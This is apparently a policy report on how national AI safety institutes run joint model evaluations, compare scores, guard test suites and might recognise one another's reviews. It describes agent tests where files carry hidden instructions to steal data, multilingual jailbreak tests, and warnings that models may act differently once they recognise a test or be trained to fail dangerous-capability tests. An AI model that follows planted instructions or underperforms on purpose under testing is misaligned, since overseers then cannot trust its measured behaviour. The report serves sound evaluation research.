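Even the borderline verdict relies on a formula that treats the two results as independent. They aren't quite, because both institutes used the same problems, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Comparing the runs problem by problem is better. The model failed about 69 problems in the British run and 48 in the American one. If the 48 were all among the 69, the runs would differ on 21 problems, all in favour of the American run, and chance would almost never produce that. If the failures did not overlap at all, the runs would differ on 117 problems, split 69 to 48, which could plausibly be chance. The headline scores don't show how much the failures overlapped, so settling the question would require the institutes' logs.

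### What the statistic misses

A laboratory can pass the *E*ₙ test by reporting a large uncertainty. In NIST's worked example, two laboratories report the same value, but the one with the larger uncertainty passes with a score of 0.689 while the other fails with 1.115. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, point out that unstable measurements make the test easier to pass, and find that better criteria would turn some passes into inconclusive results.

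On SQuAD2.0, the British and American results would have agreed if each institute had published a margin of about ±6.7 points. A margin that wide would be somewhat reasonable, because a margin of ±0.4 covers only chance differences in which questions are on the test, not the effect of using another prompt. *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation* (2021) explains that measurement specialists use the term "reproducibility" for how far results vary when the place, operator and instrument change. A margin that allowed for other sensible prompts would have to be several points wide. But margins that wide would also have hidden Singapore's error on GSM8K, where the gap was 6.5 points. Institutes would do better to publish the narrow margin for their own prompt and, separately, the range across prompts.

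*E*ₙ also cannot show which institute is right. Laboratories normally compare their results with a reference value, such as the mass of a weight measured by a national laboratory, but nobody has a reference value for how well Llama reads. European Accreditation's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2026), which cover comparisons among seven or fewer laboratories, advise that any performance scores should be for information only where no reliable reference value exists. Such comparisons can still reveal outliers and show how well results repeat, and the three institutes used theirs for these purposes.

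### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, looked at translation and grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The complete set had 699 prompts, but some languages had only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

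A third model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and people fluent in the language checked its decisions. The published scores used the human verdicts. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Jailbreaks worked best, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages.

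The human and automated judges disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. The most common disagreements were over responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one test, the user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man at a given address could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair must be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the human judge rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the plan. An institute that used only the automated judge could therefore publish a noticeably different score for the same responses.

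Human grading is also imperfect. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, and most languages had only a few annotators. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an earlier summary, reports that reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language, despite detailed guides. Two people would probably also have disagreed in some of the cases where a person and the automated judge did.

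Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses according to Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since the start of 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says more generally that the same output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on local rules, infrastructure and institutions.

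A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking skills. Britain ran 800 attempts at the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, in English and Korean, and 130,000 attempts at a French test. This time the members agreed on prompts and software before they started, which made the results quicker to review than in the pilot.

### Agents that use tools

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps with tools such as email or a file manager. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

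The first part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could do no real harm. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged them alongside human annotators.

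| | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: tasks passed | 33–57% | 46% |
| Model B: tasks passed | 14–35% | 23% |
| Judge C: disagreement with humans | 15–36% | 23% |
| Judge D: disagreement with humans | 23–41% | 28% |

UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, gives the average figures for the judges, which are about as large as the difference between the two agents' average pass rates. The judges were also more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so automated grading could make Mandarin safeguards look weaker than others when people would see no such difference. People and judges often disagreed about agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. People failed these agents for going along with part of the request, while some judges passed them because they had not finished it.

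The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent that could not use its tools failed some of the innocent tasks even if it did nothing unsafe, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution. Incompetence could also help an agent pass. Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following them in Farsi. The Canadian team studying the Farsi results expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. France's team concluded that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each kind of task, which would at least keep failures from incompetence on one kind from offsetting safe behavior on another.

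With only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 4 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Different counting rules added a little more variation. The Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French team gives it as 60%, a difference of four or five tasks. The teams may have differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could assess. Translators also introduced errors, for instance by translating a name in a task but not in the tool that had to recognise it, which made the tool fail.

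### Which settings mattered in the hacking tests

In the other part of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU institutes tested two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden flag. They used Cybench again, along with Intercode, a set of 79 easier puzzles. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

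The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of model made much less difference. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis. An agent without its Python tool, for example, could run Python from the command line, although such workarounds used far more tokens.

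Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced hardly any extra successes, even though Model E had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The model often used its tokens to repeat plans that had already failed.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. That model is Model E in Seah and colleagues' main analysis, but Model F in their list of key findings and in UK AISI's summary. The detailed results support Model E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. In the fraud and leakage tests, South Korea's institute found no significant effect of temperature on Model A.

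These findings seem to contradict the pilot, where small technical details changed a score by more than 6 points. A likely explanation is that a token limit matters only when it stops a model from finishing. At least one limit in the pilot was low enough to do that, while 2.5 million tokens was more than these models could use well. A more capable model might still benefit from a higher limit. The exercise also couldn't rule out modest effects, because it covered two models and the results had wide margins of error.

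The institutes also found errors in the puzzles. One Intercode prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or services, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, so the institutes could not simply add them to the scores. Someone had to read the transcripts to find the wrong file name, because it would have affected everyone who used that version of the puzzle and so would not have shown up in a comparison of scores between institutes.

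Scores can also depend on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and for Model F the figure was 57%. A puzzle that a model solves three times out of ten counts as 0.3 in an average, but as a full success if one solution is enough. Averaging suits an evaluation concerned with a user who needs the model to work every time, while accepting one solution suits an evaluation concerned with an attacker who can keep trying. Two institutes with identical logs could therefore publish very different scores if one was concerned with the user and the other with the attacker.

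### Question format and scaffolding

Developers often put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, splits up its work or has it check its own answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores measured without a scaffold still hold with one. It analysed 60,112 responses from the February 2026 versions of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The tests measured social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes).

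Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the share of safe responses by only 0.8 percentage points on average. One let the model use simple tools in a loop, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split a question into parts, gave each part to a separate copy of the model and combined the answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split up a question. The copies then answered an open question, and a final step had to turn their replies into one of the choices. The lower score may partly reflect this change in the question rather than a less safe model.

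The average also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An institute therefore could not correct for the scaffold by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

Gringras then compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions without a scaffold. Measured safety on the bias and sycophancy tests was about 5 to 20 points higher with the open versions. The format also changed the ranking on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 with open ones. Software marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the grading. This hardly matters when two institutes compare scores, because an institute that switched to open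 questions would normally have to change its grading too.

Overall, the choice of test explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. This fits the hacking exercise, where the choice of puzzles also mattered most. Ignoring scaffolds would still be unwise, given the results for Claude and Llama. The study did not test dangerous abilities such as hacking, so the effects may differ in size in the reviews that governments care most about.

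Scoring rules also caused problems. If Gringras had identified refusals by keyword search instead of using a model as a judge, four of the study's five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a bug in the software that extracted answers created a false 48-point gap. Gringras found the bug by checking the raw responses against their scores, much as the three institutes had done with GSM8K.

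## Shared test suites and common testing practice

Most of the gaps between institutes' results in the joint exercises came from differences in prompts, graders or software. Institutes can prevent many such gaps by agreeing in advance how they will test. They might agree only on how to report results, or on every detail of testing, including the number of attempts at each task.

### From a common report form to a common protocol

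The table lists what institutes can share, from least to most.

| What institutes share | Differences it removes | Differences it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | None, but readers can see why scores differ | All |
| Software | Faults in each institute's own code for running tests | Tasks, prompts, grading |
| Scoring rules | Different marks for the same answer | Different answers, caused by other tasks or prompts |
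| Tasks | Harder questions at one institute than at another | Prompts, tools, token limits |
| Whole protocol | Prompts, tools, limits, number of attempts, choice of host | Chance, and what the score means for safety |

Reporting rules are the easiest option and can be very useful. Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura (2026) present Every Eval Ever, a standard file format and public database for test results. By June 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and each file can store the model's answer to every question. Files like these could have shown whether the British and American results on GSM8K really disagreed.

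In its post for ISED, the Canadian institute proposes that almost every report include a confidence interval, so that readers can see whether a gap between two scores could be due to chance.

Shared software saves institutes from writing their own code for sending questions to a model, handling errors and keeping logs. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot handle these tasks and come with many public tests already installed.

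Shared scoring rules would have prevented part of the GSM8K problem in 2024, when Singapore's software failed to recognise some correct answers. They would not have removed the effect of the token limit, which is part of the testing protocol.

A protocol should also specify whether the model can use the internet. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers this choice particularly important because a model with access may look up the answers. The choice of host also matters because, as NAAIMES warns, the same model may have materially different abilities when served by different companies, for example if one of them stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Some variation will remain under any protocol, since even a temperature of zero does not make two runs identical.

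### What the Network agreed in 2026

The Network's members published eight areas of consensus and five open questions in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, use repeatable methods, estimate uncertainty, check the quality of their results even when resources are short, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. According to AISI, they did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. They also had not settled how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

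The best practice document that followed in July is much more specific. It covers existing automated tests and is for third-party evaluators, who test models for governments and businesses.

NAAIMES advises evaluators always to mark answers the same way but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. This is sensible, but it allows two institutes with different purposes to publish very different scores for the same model. The British and American prompts for SQuAD2.0, for example, would both be acceptable under this advice. Readers can interpret such a gap only if each institute states its purpose, as NAAIMES asks.

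To keep prompt tuning from inflating the score, the document also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. This makes the final score less precise when a test is small. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score. If a model solves half of 10 puzzles, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 8 points if it solves half of all 40. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more than the set's share of the total.

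If a benchmark has no such division, NAAIMES tells evaluators to create and document their own. Two institutes that did this separately would report scores on different puzzles, so they would do better to agree on one division before either starts tuning.

The advice on records could help institutes find the cause of a disagreement quickly. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model and any automated grader, along with the model's version, its host, the code and the settings. They should also record every prompt change and its effect, and whether safeguards were on or off. A second institute could probably rebuild the test from these records.

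To detect a badly hosted model, NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigating large discrepancies. This recommendation needs more caution. The comparison will catch some faults, but an institute that investigates only when its results differ from the developer's may miss an error that both have made.

### Why common practice leaves criteria untouched

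The Network's guidance leaves out safeguard tests, most of the special problems of testing agents, human uplift studies, expert assessments of specialised work, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, adds that the guidance does not explain how to build new tests.

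Reviewers who look for dangerous capabilities rely heavily on these methods. An institute could therefore follow the guidance in the quickest part of its review and do the rest its own way. The Network's planned work on agents and NIST's draft on uplift may close some of the gaps, though the draft is only American guidance.

The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it cannot make review criteria consistent. NAAIMES uses "scoring criteria" to mean the rules for deciding whether an answer is correct, whereas a review's criteria determine how many correct answers are too many. Institutes A and C in the earlier example could both follow the guidance fully and still reach opposite conclusions.

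This gap probably made agreement easier. An official can accept a rule about keeping logs without committing the government to a view of acceptable risk, but a common limit would oblige the government to act, or at least to explain why it had not.

A companion paper from the French institute comes closer to addressing criteria. According to AISI, it advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. An institute that stated in writing, before testing, which results would change its next step would have set itself a limit. The Network could ask every member to do this without asking them all to choose the same limit.

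### American, European and expert rules

Much of the Network's guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST invited comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its areas of consensus. NIST said at the time of their publication that these areas reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts.

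The American draft, from NIST, has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document has chapters on the first two but not the third, although it does advise evaluators to state their uncertainty. NIST's draft also asks evaluators to limit their claims to what the test supports, and it describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice.

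Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises this structure but argues that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often produce different outcomes when given the same task under identical conditions. Two agents can therefore have the same average score even though one always fails the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, and the other fails unpredictably. Between early 2024 and late 2025, models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

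If institutes in two countries share a test suite but run each task only once, their scores may differ because the model performs inconsistently from one run to the next. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and recommend that evaluators also reword the prompts.

Another comment, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks NIST to address tests used for certification, because people increasingly use evaluation results in regulation and insurance. A certificate needs a pass mark, which good testing practice alone does not provide.

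The EU's code of practice has more force because it is linked to the AI Act. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the model's performance on the test and not, for instance, a software bug. It has external validity if it carries over to conditions outside the test. It is reproducible if someone else can obtain the same result.

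The Network's advice on logs and debugging could help a developer's testers meet two of these requirements. External validity is harder to achieve, since even a well-documented multiple-choice test does not show what the model would do for a determined attacker. The EU code also comes closer than the Network's guidance to setting criteria, because it names four risks that signatories must always assess. But it lets the developer argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

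Independent experts have also published guidance, through a project called Evals-Consensus. The guidance came out in June 2026 and is based on a public consultation and the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. According to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several countries signed a statement supporting the guidance.

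*Evaluation Cards* (2026) contains a systematic review of evaluation practices. Researchers were using the review as material for a Delphi exercise, probably the same one. Two reviewers worked on each step to reduce bias. The paper acknowledges that the review relied on subjective judgment and may under-represent new or marginal views because it drew on highly cited work. Agreement among experts who start from such a review shows which practices are well established, but it is weaker evidence that those practices produce accurate results.

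| Rules | Intended users | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network best practice, July 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Guidance | Choosing and running existing automated tests |
| NIST AI 800-2, January 2026 draft | Developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Voluntary | The same, plus analysis and reporting |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Developers who sign it | A way to show compliance with the AI Act | Validity and reproducibility, among much else |
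| Evals-Consensus guidance, June 2026 | Anyone who evaluates AI | Voluntary | Building, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations |

### Published tasks leak

Once institutes publish a test, its questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. Some testers put a distinctive line of text, called a "canary string", in their files to help them detect later whether a model was trained on them, but it does not reliably keep the files out of training data.

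The Canadian institute's answer is to keep part of each test private as a control. Suppose an institute divides 400 tasks at random, publishes 200 and keeps the rest private. A new model solves 80% of the public tasks and 65% of the private ones. This 15-point gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It suggests a leak, and the institute can then rely on the 65%.

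Evaluators still disagree about how much of a test suite to keep private. The Canadian institute thinks that only withholding a large proportion of the tasks would substantially reduce the risk of developers training models for the test, because developers can use the published tasks to generate similar ones. But a mostly private suite is harder for outsiders to check.

### Private tasks need a keeper

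The Canadian institute suggests that impartial third parties, including the Network's members, look after the private tasks. NIST has started a programme that works in this way, the AI Technology Evaluation, which it describes as a closed environment where it tests models on data their developers have not seen (NIST, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that data owners supply unpublished datasets, developers supply their models, and the first tests are due in August 2026. Data owners don't have to trust developers with their data, but both groups have to trust NIST.

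A private test suite is harder to arrange between countries. If all ten members of the Network held copies, it could leak from any of them. If only one member held it, the other nine would depend on that institute to run the tests for them. The White House's attempt in September to delay British access to American models shows that such an arrangement could break down for political reasons.

Biological evaluations are particularly sensitive. NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group that compares methods for these evaluations across jurisdictions (NTI, 2026). Its members will not request or exchange benchmark content, evaluation data, source code or model weights. They can still agree on how to report results and on what a test should distinguish, such as helping a novice from extending what an expert can already do.

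Another option is to let independent organisations run private tests and publish only the results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that AI companies submit their internal tests to such organisations, which could run them on a wider range of models. This would produce more comparable scores, but outsiders could not inspect the tasks, so the organisation's own staff would have to read the transcripts for faults like the wrong file name in Intercode.

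Tasks are also hard to keep private when an institute tests a closed model through the developer's service, because they pass through the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep the tasks, but the institute may have no way to check.

### Tests become too easy

A test is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish between the strongest models. GSM8K was already close to this point in the 2024 pilot, and two OpenAI models have since beaten AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

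Institutes can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but they lose the comparison with earlier models. They could partly preserve it by running both tests on several models. NAAIMES also recommends numbering each version so that readers can tell a redesign from a minor correction.

An international suite would need frequent updates, and formal standards bodies are slow. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the two main international bodies, ISO and IEC, typically revise their standards every five years. The Network could act faster, though it took about 20 months after its launch to produce its first guidance document.

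Saturation is less of a problem when a review uses a fixed limit. If the limit is 60% and every new model scores about 95%, the test still shows that they all exceed the limit. It cannot show how far their abilities go beyond the test, which officials would want to know when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

### Developers may train for a known suite

Even if the questions never leak, a developer that knows what kind of tasks to expect can train its model for them. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid standards may encourage this. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a NIST draft from August 2026 raises the same concern by citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure may stop being a good one once it becomes a target. The draft gives organisations a method for building their own assessments in place of what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation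 Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". This method suits a company choosing a model for its own work, but if every national institute followed it, their scores would be much harder to compare.

Reviewers could select test tasks at random from a large private collection. Romero and colleagues describe a paper that uses game theory to argue for this. A developer that cannot predict the tasks has more reason to improve its model broadly than to prepare for a narrow test.

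The argument assumes that developers want high scores, but they may prefer low ones on tests of dangerous abilities. Leaked answers to a hacking test would make a model look more dangerous than it is, whereas training it to refuse or fail anything that resembles the test would make it look safer. Selecting tasks at random gives little protection against such training if all the tasks have a recognisable form.

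A model may also behave differently in tests without any such plan by the developer. NAAIMES warns that models may act differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and that they may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models could recognise a suite more easily if many institutes use it for years. Institutes can vary the format of the tests and also run them on versions of the model that are not trained to refuse. They can also keep some tests of their own, which would help against blind spots in the shared suite.

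### Who runs the tests

A shared suite does not give every institute the same control over testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published records of the Network's three joint exercises. It noted who designed the tests and who ran the models in each of 29 cases (ten institutes in three exercises, excluding the United States in the last).

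The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in the exercise on agents. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises.

Canada and Kenya both contributed substantially in other ways. Canada translated prompts, graded responses and analysed the results in Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya did similar work in Kiswahili and, for the exercise on agents, also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the reports, the lead institute, which supplied the scoring tools, also ran Kenya's tasks. Of the four institutes that helped design the agent exercise without leading it, only Kenya's did not run models.

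The report on the 2024 pilot names only the pilot's three leaders, so the roles of the other seven members are undocumented. The records also do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or were content to do other work. Canada is a wealthy country, which suggests that national income does not fully explain why some members did not run models.

The division of work still matters for consistency. An institute that has never run a suite will find it hard to check another institute's score, and it may not be able to repeat the test when the developer updates the model. In the exercise on agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the graders, though they don't claim that the division of work caused the errors. They recommend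 that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise and be free to publish its findings. The Network could follow these recommendations in its next exercise without changing its guidance.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing tasks to a test from setting its rules, such as what counts as harm and how graders measure it. Kenya contributed tasks to the exercise on agents but had little control over the rules. In the earlier exercise on languages, the members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the graders' guide to applying them.

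These rules matter more in some tests than in others. In a hacking test, someone first decides that hacking is a risk worth measuring, and then the model either finds the flag or doesn't. In a safeguard test, graders must judge whether each response is acceptable. A common rule can be wrong for some countries. In the prompt about "The Waste Land", for example, helping someone copy the poem broke no copyright in Canada.

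Whoever chooses the tasks in a test suite influences what counts as dangerous. In October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemical risks made through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other governments that adopted it would be relying on a private company and an American agency to judge which chemistry tasks matter. That may be acceptable in chemistry, where experts in different countries can check the choice of tasks. It would be harder to accept for political content or privacy, particularly since NIST says that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "reflect American values".

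*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could set common rules. The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, who include the United States, Britain and the EU, would have high expertise and could respond quickly, but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A global body would have more legitimacy but would be slower and have less expertise. A group built around the United States and China would fall in between on speed and legitimacy. The paper considers safety thresholds best suited to the Seoul signatories because they have similar values and attitudes to risk. Kenya was not a signatory, so a threshold they set would leave out the Network's only African member.

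The Network's members could share a core of tasks with clear outcomes, such as hacking puzzles, and score them by the same rules. Each country could then add its own tasks on matters such as fraud, privacy and copyright, use local graders, and publish its scoring rules. The Network would therefore not need a single definition of harm for every test. Kenya, for example, could decide what counts as a dangerous answer about mobile-phone fraud, and other institutes could read its rules before using its scores.

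## Mutual recognition: when one body can accept another's review

Even with a shared test suite, each institute has to run the tests itself. Mutual recognition would let an institute skip some of that work by accepting another institute's work. Governments have decades of experience with such arrangements for chemicals, security products and aircraft.

### Data, results and conclusions

Suppose AISI has tested a new model's hacking ability, and the EU AI Office wants to use that work. The AI Office could accept AISI's data (the model's outputs and the records of how AISI obtained them), the resulting score, or AISI's conclusion about whether the score is a reason for concern.

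| What the AI Office accepts | What it still does itself | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scores the outputs and applies its own limit | AISI's records and its elicitation |
| Result | Applies its own limit | AISI's scoring as well |
| Conclusion | Decides what to do about it | AISI's limit and risk model as well |

Accepting data requires the least trust, but still requires some. The accepting body might learn from the logs that AISI had put too little effort into its prompts, but not what the model would have done with better ones.

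A finding of danger is easier to accept than a finding of safety. If the logs show a model breaking into a realistic network from start to finish, another institute only has to check that the logs are genuine and the test was fair. If the model failed, the institute also has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. A false alarm may delay a launch, but that is less serious than releasing a dangerous model because a review wrongly cleared it. Institutes could therefore start by accepting each other's warnings. This would do little for developers, however, because they mainly want other countries to accept their clearances.

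### The argument for accepting a conclusion

The case for accepting another institute's conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Both reviews ask the same question.
2. They are equally rigorous.
3. The model that the institute reviewed is the one the developer releases.
4. The receiving institute can inspect the reasons for the conclusion.

One body can more realistically accept a narrow finding from another, such as a model's success rate on a named set of tasks with its safeguards off, than a whole review. Whole reviews rarely measure the same thing. A Chinese assessment of political content cannot replace a British test of hacking, and even two hacking tests measure different things if only one institute switches off the safeguards.

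An institute can accept another's review if that review is at least as rigorous as its own, so recognition can be one-way. An institute that has never tested agents could accept AISI's results without AISI accepting anything in return. Rigor can also vary by subject, because an institute with excellent cybersecurity staff may have nobody who can design a biology test.

If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can easily check whether the released model is the one that was reviewed. The institute can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the reviewed file, and anyone with a copy of the released file can compute its code. If the codes differ, the file has changed. With a closed model, outsiders see only the developer's service, so they have to rely on the developer to report which version it runs and which safeguards are on. The developer may also use different filters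 in different countries. A recognized finding should therefore name the version and settings, and it should lapse when they change materially.

Inspecting the reasons for a conclusion is a way to find out whether the other premises are true, though it doesn't make the conclusion more accurate. Other evidence can sometimes serve the same purpose. Dutch weapons reviewers, for example, may accept a foreign government's assurance because they have long experience of its reviews. The oldest AI institutes are only about three years old, so they have a short record to rely on and more need to look at each other's evidence.

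Even if all four premises hold, recognition removes the chance that a second review will catch what the first missed. Suppose each of two institutes misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time, but if one accepts the other's review, the figure stays at 20%. Real institutes share tests and software, so some of their mistakes are the same and a second review helps less than this. A second review is still most useful where methods are unsettled, and *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on Britain and the EU, recommends that institutes duplicate the interpretation of tests whose methods are uncertain.

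### Chemicals: shared data and separate decisions

In the 1970s, some governments discovered that laboratories had submitted fraudulent safety studies, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2015). The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, responded with principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). These cover how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives a study, whatever the scientific method. In 1981, OECD members agreed to accept each other's data from studies that follow the principles.

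Under the system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, a company that wants to sell a pesticide in several countries has a laboratory test it by one of more than 160 agreed methods. The laboratory keeps its raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct the study long afterwards. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, in most countries every two to three years, and audit some of its studies. Officials from other countries check the inspectors' work, normally once a decade.

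The OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) sets three conditions under which a participating government must accept a study. The study must follow the agreed methods and principles, a national programme must have inspected the laboratory, and that programme must have passed the OECD's evaluation. The government cannot ask the company to repeat a study that meets these conditions.

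Under OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), each government still makes its own decision about the product. It interprets the results itself, decides which kinds of data it requires, and can ask for additional tests. It can also refuse a product even if it accepts every study. This makes the agreement much easier to join, because a government with a low tolerance for risk gives up only the right to demand that an experiment be repeated.

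The inspections became a condition only later. The Government of Canada notes that a 1989 decision limited compulsory acceptance to data from countries that set up monitoring authorities. Countries outside the OECD join in stages. A new participant first agrees to accept other countries' data, but they can reject its data until its inspection programme passes an evaluation. This gives it a good reason to build a credible programme.

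All 38 OECD members and seven other countries now take part, according to the OECD. In 2019, it estimated that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, about twice its 2010 estimate.

Inspection does not rule out fraud. Early in 2020, German media reported that the laboratory LPT may have manipulated study results. *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), from Germany's risk assessment agency, BfR, explained that 24 of LPT's studies had been part of the European assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate, along with more than 900 other studies and publications. LPT had not done the long-term toxicity tests, which are the main evidence on whether glyphosate causes cancer. BfR saw no reason to question the overall assessment, and it considered falsification under good laboratory practice possible only with great effort and criminal intent.

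The European group reassessing glyphosate would reject the studies if investigators proved fraud or if serious doubts arose about the laboratory's procedures, according to *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), a statement on the website of Ctgb, the Dutch pesticide authority. The assessment could do without 24 studies because it had many others. A review of an AI model may depend on a single institute's test of a particular ability, so a faulty test would do more damage.

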